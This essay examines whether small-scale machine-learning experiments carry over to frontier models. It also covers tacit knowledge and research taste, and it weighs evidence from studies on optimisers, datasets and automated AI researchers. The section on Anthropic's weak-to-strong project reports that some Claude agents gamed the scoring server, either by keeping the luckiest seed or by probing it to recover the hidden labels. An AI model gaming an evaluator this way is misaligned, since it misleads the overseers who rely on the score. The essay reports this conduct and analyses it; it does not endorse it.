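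Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If the new one splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01 per token. Without a correction, this could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though it wouldn't explain a sharp fall two years later. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

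### Planning after a break in the trend

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see loss plotted against training compute, as a scaling law requires. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered the loss by using more compute on the same scaling curve or by finding a recipe with a better curve. In the invented example, the baseline's loss could fall from 2.331 to 2.201 with ten times the compute, or with the same compute and a recipe that lowers A from 1.00 to 0.79.

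OpenAI knows how much compute it used, so it can tell whether a model improved because of more compute or a better recipe. If it only used more compute, its earlier ladders (series of training runs at increasing scale) are still valid. If it has a better recipe, it needs a new ladder, and its staff may have to retest many proposed changes. A change that lowered the old recipe's loss by 0.01 might do nothing for the new one, perhaps because the change and the new recipe fix the same weakness. Small experiments therefore go out of date sooner when recipes improve faster.

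Correctly predicting a model's loss also doesn't establish what the finished model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

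New abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, they began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks research on training algorithms could see a similarly rapid series of results as early as 2027, and that the next big change in abilities might come at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one. OpenAI can use its ladders to estimate when it will reach that loss, but not to work out which new abilities to test for.

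## How often do small-scale results fail to carry over?

A lab rarely learns whether its small-scale results were wrong, because it almost never trains the rejected version of a model at full size. Measuring how often such results are wrong requires training larger models for every option, including the rejected ones. Several research groups have done this, but their larger models have only about one billion weights, like the largest ones in the optimiser paper.

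### Ranking datasets with small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether researchers can use small models to choose between training datasets for larger ones. They built 25 datasets by mixing and filtering public collections of text. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from four million to one billion weights, with three random seeds per size on each dataset. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better billion-weight models, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

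Comparing 25 datasets two at a time gives 300 pairs. Results from models with 150 million weights, which need about 2% as much compute as the largest models, correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. They were wrong for about 60 pairs, while guessing would be wrong for about 150.

Some of these mistakes would do a lab very little harm, because some pairs of datasets were nearly tied. Changing only the random seed could move a billion-parameter model's score on a test by about two percentage points. But a lab trying to improve an already good dataset is mostly choosing between near ties.

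Ranking datasets at a single size fails if their curves cross at a larger size, as the two curves did in the ladder example. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, which could in principle predict a crossing. None of them gave better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. The curves seemed to cross often, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

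Whether small-scale results carry over also depends on how the small models are trained, so some failures are avoidable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs, compared dataset rankings from small and large models. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they were trained at much lower ones.

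The 80% figure applies to a roughly 50-fold increase in compute. Llama 3 took more than 50,000 times as much compute as the largest DataDecide models, and nobody has trained 25 versions of a model that size to see whether the ranking still holds.

### Speedups that came from a weak baseline

Papers on new optimisers commonly claim that their optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 0.5 billion weights, and a few of the best on models of 1.2 billion. They measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach the same loss, divided by the number the new optimiser needed. The optimiser in the running example, which saves 25% of the steps, has a speedup of 1.33.

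Much of the claimed advantage came from poor AdamW settings that many papers had copied from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so unequal tuning alone could produce a claimed doubling of speed.

To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best optimisers went from about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest, so their saving in tokens fell from 29% to 9%. At 1.2 billion weights, the lower loss no longer improved the average score on other tests. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the fastest optimisers,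 would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion weights.

The lab in the running example couldn't tell whether its new optimiser's advantage was really fading or the larger runs had the wrong learning rate. Researchers disagree about the same question when other small-scale results seem not to carry over.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that such failures can come from scaling the learning rate incorrectly. They used the μP approach to work out how the settings of Muon and two similar optimisers, SOAP and Shampoo, should change as a model grows. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

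Small tuning errors matter this much because, as in the ladder example, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the exponent is 0.05, as some studies estimate for language models, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute (0.02 / 0.05).

Qiu and colleagues' explanation seems plausible. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, its lead over AdamW would have shrunk for that reason alone. The Chinese lab Moonshot has used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. The optimiser therefore works at that size, but without a matching AdamW run we can't tell how much compute it saved.

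### Small models are harder to tune

People tune small models too little, as well as baselines. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws hold even for models with four million weights, but only if each model's settings are close to the best possible. Many other researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million weights are too erratic for scaling laws.

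The team trained models of 4 million to 34 million weights with randomly chosen settings, kept the best run at each size, and used the resulting curve to predict how models of up to 268 million weights would perform. With four random choices of settings per size, they saw no curve. With 64 they saw one, but it predicted poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

More settings work well on larger models. At four million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. Trying four random settings therefore gives a 28% chance (1 − 0.921⁴) of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. An unlucky search on the small models distorts the whole curve of loss against model size.

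Thorough searches are practical at small sizes because small models take much less compute to train. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with four million.

Even well-tuned small models can leave it unclear which design will work better at large scale. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but spread widely further out, mainly because they gave very different values for the loss that no amount of compute could remove. The team then applied its approach to the old question of whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each block of the network. The fitted curves predicted that rescaling after each block would work better at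 large sizes if each design could have its own value for the unremovable loss, but that rescaling before would work better if both had to share one value.

The team recommended rescaling first because those models were also easier to tune and did better at the sizes it tested. This was correct, but the field had settled on it years earlier, after nearly three years of debate. A lab with a new design would have no settled answer to rely on, so it wouldn't know which of the two conflicting curves to believe.

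### Noisy tests and missing skills

Small models lack some skills, so a small experiment can't measure improvements in those skills. On a test with four choices per question, a model that can't do the task scores about 25% whichever dataset it trained on, and any difference between two such models is due to chance. With 200 questions, the standard error of that difference is over four percentage points, enough to make a useless change look like a clear success.

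Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. If a better dataset raises that probability from 10% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model still gets the question wrong, but the new measure shows the improvement. Switching to this measure raised the share of correct decisions on two coding tests from little better than guessing to about 80%, but it didn't help on two maths tests.

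Scores on other tests change with scale in ways that are hard to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

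The 61% figure doesn't measure how often a lab's predictions fail, because the tasks all came from one study and a lab can choose tests with more predictable results. Some irregular results also come from how researchers set up the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, had an irregular trend in one study and a smooth one in another that gave the models a different number of choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, and a clearer trend in another study with a wider range of losses.

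A lab might compare losses instead of test results, which is usually reasonable for changes to the model or optimiser. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss. The same is not true when the training data differs. In the 2025 study, the researchers compared two training datasets at the same loss. One gave better results on a reading test when they measured the loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on code. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also reports that a small model's loss on general text is a poor guide to which dataset will give the best large model.

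### Gains that grow or disappear with scale

A change that improves a small model may not help a large one that doesn't need it. Repeating important facts in the training data, for example, might help a small model that would otherwise forget them, but waste tokens for a larger one that learns them the first time. Improvements can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute several well-known improvements saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9 relative to the old baseline.

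That study's main finding concerns the opposite error, that a small experiment can make an important idea look minor. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for these savings in small models and found less than a factor of 10, or less than 100 when they included others' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves.

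They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was the move from Kaplan's balance between weights and tokens to Chinchilla's. At a loss that small models could reach, a transformer needed 29 times less compute than an LSTM. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models, the early transformer's advantage was 352 times. The better balance contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

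These figures are uncertain because they are themselves extrapolations from small models, with at most 29 million weights. The team acknowledges that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress favoured large models partly because researchers were looking for algorithms to suit their growing supply of compute. If so, ideas that help at every size may be more common than the historical record implies.

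Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 transformer improvements they tested saved about the same share of compute at every model size they tried. Ordinary refinements may therefore carry over fairly well, while a few of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small models. They point out that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a lab that tested only small models would drop these.

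### Effects of later training

Post-training can also change which model is better. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models' test scores after pretraining with their scores after fine-tuning on example answers. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending to a description, the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 both in models with 240 million weights and in models with one billion. On WinoGrande, where models work out what a pronoun refers to, the correlation was −0.31 in the smaller models and 0.32 in the larger ones. Smaller models with better WinoGrande scores before fine-tuning tended to have worse scores after it, so a team that tested only those models might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

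Some small-scale results do carry over. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models that used a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several studies in which scaling laws stopped working when the mix of training data changed. They conclude that small experiments alone can't establish whether a result will carry over, so somebody has to check at a larger scale.

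### How many good ideas survive a small test?

Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which 10 would help at full scale. It tests each one on a small proxy that gives the right answer 80% of the time, about as often as the 150-million-parameter models did in DataDecide. The proxy passes 8 of the 10 good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones (20%). So 26 ideas pass, and only 8 of them (31%) are good.

A pass from the same proxy is far more reliable for someone reproducing papers, who starts from ideas already reported to work. If 90 of 100 published methods are good, as in the earlier example about failed attempts, the proxy passes 72 good ones and 2 bad ones.

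| Starting point and test | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lab ideas, 10 of them good | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| The same ideas, with a test that passes only 10% of bad ones | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| The same ideas, with a second 80% test for those that pass the first | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 100 published methods, 90 of them good | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Because bad ideas are so common, the lab gains most by passing fewer of them. Halving the false passes raises the share of passing ideas that are good from 31% to 47%, while catching 9 of the 10 good ideas instead of 8 would raise it only to 33%. This is a strong reason to use compute to tune the baseline, since a weak baseline lets bad ideas pass.

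A second test helps even more, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the lab uses the same badly tuned baseline both times, most of the 18 bad ideas will pass again. The second test should also use a larger model, which costs more. If the lab can afford only five larger tests and picks five of the 26 ideas at random, it should expect to find one or two good ones. Someone who can judge the ideas well beforehand can find more.

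AI agents can make this bottleneck worse. If they produce 1,000 ideas of the same quality instead of 100, the proxy passes 260, and the lab has ten times as many candidates for the same number of large runs.

### Nine Claude agents and a result that didn't carry over

Agents can succeed on small models. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, for example, Claude agents beat two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher. This problem simulates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

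The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and s is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the human researchers' 0.23 would mean s was 64.6%, and the agents' 0.97 would mean it was 79.4%.

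In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion, both open models from the Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each training run took under two hours, so testing an idea was quick. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate sandboxes, shared their findings and code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score.

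The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the humans had. When the agents worked without these directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the humans.

The agents also cheated. Submissions were unlimited, so some agents trained many models with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

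Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested how well the agents' ideas carried over to new tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second method recovered 75% in maths but made the student worse at coding. That method depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Finally, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. The team may therefore never have tried the 97% method at production scale.

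The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects them. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they prompted the model in the wrong way. They had it reply with a single letter, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first.

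Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea at production scale, with a simple way of scoring the answers, so the failure may reflect an early trial rather than a basic limit. But it also says that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and that their methods may not work elsewhere. It adds that the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score. Failures on small models may not carry over either. Ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on them, but the researchers think these ideas might work on more capable models.

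Someone reproducing this project would use the same two Qwen models and data, and could recover 97% of the gap without discovering the problem with Sonnet 4.

### Working directly on the large model

Four months later, Claude did much better on a production model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process.

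In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, which is the difference between the checkpoint's original score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

The most important difference from the April project is that Sonnet 5 worked directly on Opus 4.8, the model it was meant to improve, so it never had to carry a method from a small model to a large one. Its 50 or so attempts took little more than an hour each on average, so it could drop anything that failed and try something else. In April, the agents made all their attempts on small models, and people then made one attempt on a large one.

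The task was also easier in some ways. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, not the training method, so its solutions already fitted Anthropic's system. The behaviours were well known and researchers had published ways of reducing most of them, whereas weak supervision was an open problem.

The measurement may also favour Sonnet 5. Its score came from Petri, a tool in which one model holds difficult conversations with another and grades its behaviour. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, and picking the best of 50 noisy results tends to overstate how good the best one is. Anthropic notes that Petri is only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and says it didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

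The August study separately tested whether fixes carry over to larger models. Agents running on Opus 4.8 first developed fixes for small open models, one behaviour at a time. Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen fixes to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and all ten still worked on a test the agents had never seen. The increase in scale was much smaller than a lab would make from a proxy to a frontier-scale run, but the result was better than the April one.

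Broader scoring probably helped. In April, the agents worked to improve one score on one dataset. In August, they had three to five tests for each behaviour, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two of three tests and none of it on the third would score zero, compared with 60% under an ordinary average, so the agents couldn't succeed by exploiting one test. When the researchers had agents improve their score on a single test instead, the results didn't generalise.

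Labs can therefore avoid much of the transfer problem when experiments on the real model take little compute, as they often do in post-training. Chen and colleagues expect such testing to get harder, because some bad behaviour may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and each test would then take days too. Labs can't test this way in pretraining, so an agent choosing an optimiser for a frontier-scale run would have to rely on small models, as the agents did in April.

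## How much depends on knowledge nobody has written down?

When small experiments leave a question open, a lab relies on the judgement of people who have trained many models. One of them might look at the new optimiser's shrinking advantage and suspect the learning rate, without being able to fully explain why. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. People use it but haven't written it down, and perhaps can't do so in full, so a model that had read every machine learning paper could still lack it.

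### Lasers and nuclear weapons

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side they are falling to, and Polanyi noted that at twice the speed they need to turn only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not teach a beginner to ride.

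In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied the role of unwritten knowledge in physics. He interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He traced where each laboratory had got its information. No team had succeeded using written sources alone, and every team with a working laser had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to someone who knew the design but had never built the laser wasn't enough, and some teams failed even with good contacts.

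One detail missing from the written sources was the length of a wire. The wire between a capacitor and one of the electrodes had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show lengths. People who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered. Physicists later understood why it did, and after that anyone could write it down, so some tacit knowledge is tacit only for a time.

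*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that if testing stopped and the designers retired, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, even with all the documents intact. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed staff of the American weapons laboratories and compared how several countries had built their first bombs. Designers told them that computer simulations were too approximate to settle whether a new design would work, so designers also needed judgement, which they had learned from older colleagues and from test explosions.

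The historical evidence that building a nuclear weapon depends on unwritten knowledge is suggestive but hard to interpret. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. The Los Alamos laboratory had needed only 27 months from its opening to the first test. But the Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build reactors, which would have taken years however much its scientists knew. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes also all succeeded.

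The weapons designers were in a position much like a frontier lab's. They could make only a few full-scale attempts, had imperfect predictions from methods that took fewer resources, and relied on experienced people to decide when to trust those predictions.

### What a machine learning paper leaves out

Most of what a paper omits isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. The optimiser paper might leave out all of the following:

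| What is missing | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Details cut for space | How the learning rate warms up | Yes |
| Failed attempts | Five earlier versions of the update rule | Yes, if anybody kept the records |
| Secrets | The settings a company uses in its own models | Yes, but the company won't publish them |
| Judgement | How the team knew that the sixth version was worth trying | Only partly |

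Missing details cause a lot of trouble. Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, reported in 2019 that he had tried to reimplement 255 papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5%. Where he wrote to the authors with questions, he reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of those whose authors didn't. This looks like Collins's finding about personal contact, but the authors replied by email. Anything they could put in an email could have gone into a longer appendix. (Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.)

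Researchers sometimes don't realise that a detail matters. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, with its predecessor, TRPO. They found that most of PPO's advantage came from small choices in its code, such as how it scaled rewards. Researchers had treated these choices as side details or hadn't described them at all, so someone who worked from the main idea without copying the code might not get the benefit.

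Companies also withhold information on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Accounts of failure are even rarer, though there are exceptions, such as DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model, which has a section on two methods the team couldn't get to work.

A lab can give its own agents nearly all of this as text, through configuration files, records of abandoned runs and the messages in which staff argued about those runs. An agent's work also leaves a transcript, so more of the lab's know-how gets written down as agents do more of the research. Someone reproducing a paper has much less to read. The missing details and secrets are therefore a barrier for outsiders, while an AI system inside the lab might be held back only by the judgement.

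### Choosing the next step

Researchers usually call this judgement research taste, meaning the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth an experiment. It covers decisions ranging from what to try in the next hour to what a team should work on for a year.

Anthropic tested the smallest of these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a test. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. Anthropic showed Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step over the researcher's 51% of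 the time, and the later Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were detours and half were strong moves, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would win 42% overall. It would win more than half overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions.

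The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a detour too. The improvement between models is more informative than either score because all the models faced the same 129 moments. The improvement is probably real, although each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way.

### Judging research proposals

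For larger decisions, such as which project to start, it can take months to learn who was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore tested whether models agree with experienced people. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, each answering one of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

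Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which the person felt strongly confident. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. To get reliable labels, the team kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimated that another researcher would agree with their labels 77% of the time.

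Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score in the original test, 60%, and the worst was about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Newer models haven't clearly improved on Fable 5's score. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other newer models scored near chance.

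Part of the problem is a specific mistake that Baig and colleagues found. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A lab could fix this mistake by changing the prompt or the training, so it isn't evidence that models can't acquire taste.

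The human standard has weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels record only what the experts preferred, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right.

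### Designing experiments and finding questions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring the results of experiments that are actually run. It gave models eight new research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or training a small language model. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI system, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre chip. Twenty-four people with relevant research experience attempted the tasks under the same rules, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt at each task served as the benchmark.

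The measure was compute efficiency. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the best of the experts. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

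This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can't design experiments well, but the tasks suited them because a model could get a reliable score after every experiment, usually within ten minutes. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and left the model to judge its own progress. On those versions, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without scores. Still, a lab testing an optimiser for a frontier-scale run is in a situation closer to the versions with hidden scores.

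The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake a lucky run for progress. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

Taste should also let a researcher guess a result and skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, together with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. Repeating the previous score gave an average scaled error of 0.61, while even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

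None of the 540 model solutions the team classified contained a component new to the literature. Most followed a known recipe or combined published methods. The human solutions contained no new components either, so this may reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit rather than a lack of inventiveness in the models.

*TasteVal* supplies the research problem, and choosing one may be harder. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test rewards agreement with people, so a brilliant idea that nobody published in 2026 would score badly.

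Similar evidence comes from outside machine learning. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### How newcomers caught up

Several new companies have matched frontier labs within about two years, which would be unlikely if those labs depended heavily on knowledge that nobody could write down. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and in February 2025 its Grok 3 model took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. R1 matched o1 on several tests of maths and coding, although OpenAI had neither published its method nor let users see o1's full reasoning.

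Newcomers can also learn a good deal of the craft by reading. Hugging Face has described how it lost a trillion tokens of training, and in 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT, including the crashes and restarts. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one lab and join a rival soon afterwards.

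But knowledge that spreads when staff change jobs is carried by people, as Collins saw with the laser. xAI's founding team came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other established labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers packages worth more than $100 million. It already had the chips and could read the same papers as everyone else, so it presumably thought these people knew something the papers didn't contain. It may also have been paying for general ability, or to weaken its rivals.

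DeepSeek fits this explanation less well. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind its main papers had never left China to study or work. Those researchers can't have learned the craft inside an American lab, but they had time to develop their own, because DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had been running large GPU clusters for years and R1 built on a series of earlier models. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the model underneath R1, excluded its earlier research and experiments. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek could have acquired some of OpenAI's skill from those outputs without anyone describing how to produce it.

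Catching up is also easier than going first. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to three, a follower will need two. The follower also knows that success is possible, so it won't give up after early failures and reassign its chips. DeepSeek and xAI are therefore good evidence that a capable team can rebuild a frontier lab's unwritten knowledge within a couple of years, but weaker evidence about how much judgement the leading lab needed to acquire that knowledge.

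### When experiments can replace taste

A lab could also make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. After its agents beat two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, Anthropic suggested that cheap experiments might let agents "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take excellent taste. Anthropic has also argued that taste matters less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

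How far this works depends on the price of an experiment. Suppose one idea in ten is good, but a researcher with taste picks good ideas three times in ten. A lab would then need ten experiments on average to find a good idea without taste and 3.3 with it, so taste would save 6.7 experiments. The 40 chip-hours in a *TasteVal* attempt cost about $100, so if each idea took that much computing, taste would save $670 per good idea. The average human attempt cost about $9,100, mostly in salary, so trying everything would be cheaper than paying that much for taste. If each experiment cost $1 million, taste would save $6.7 million per good idea.

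Brute force also requires a reliable way to recognise good ideas. Anthropic expects that checking results, rather than generating ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. The more ideas an agent tries, the more bad ones will pass a small test, as they did with the lab's 80% proxy.

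## What does coordination among many teams add?

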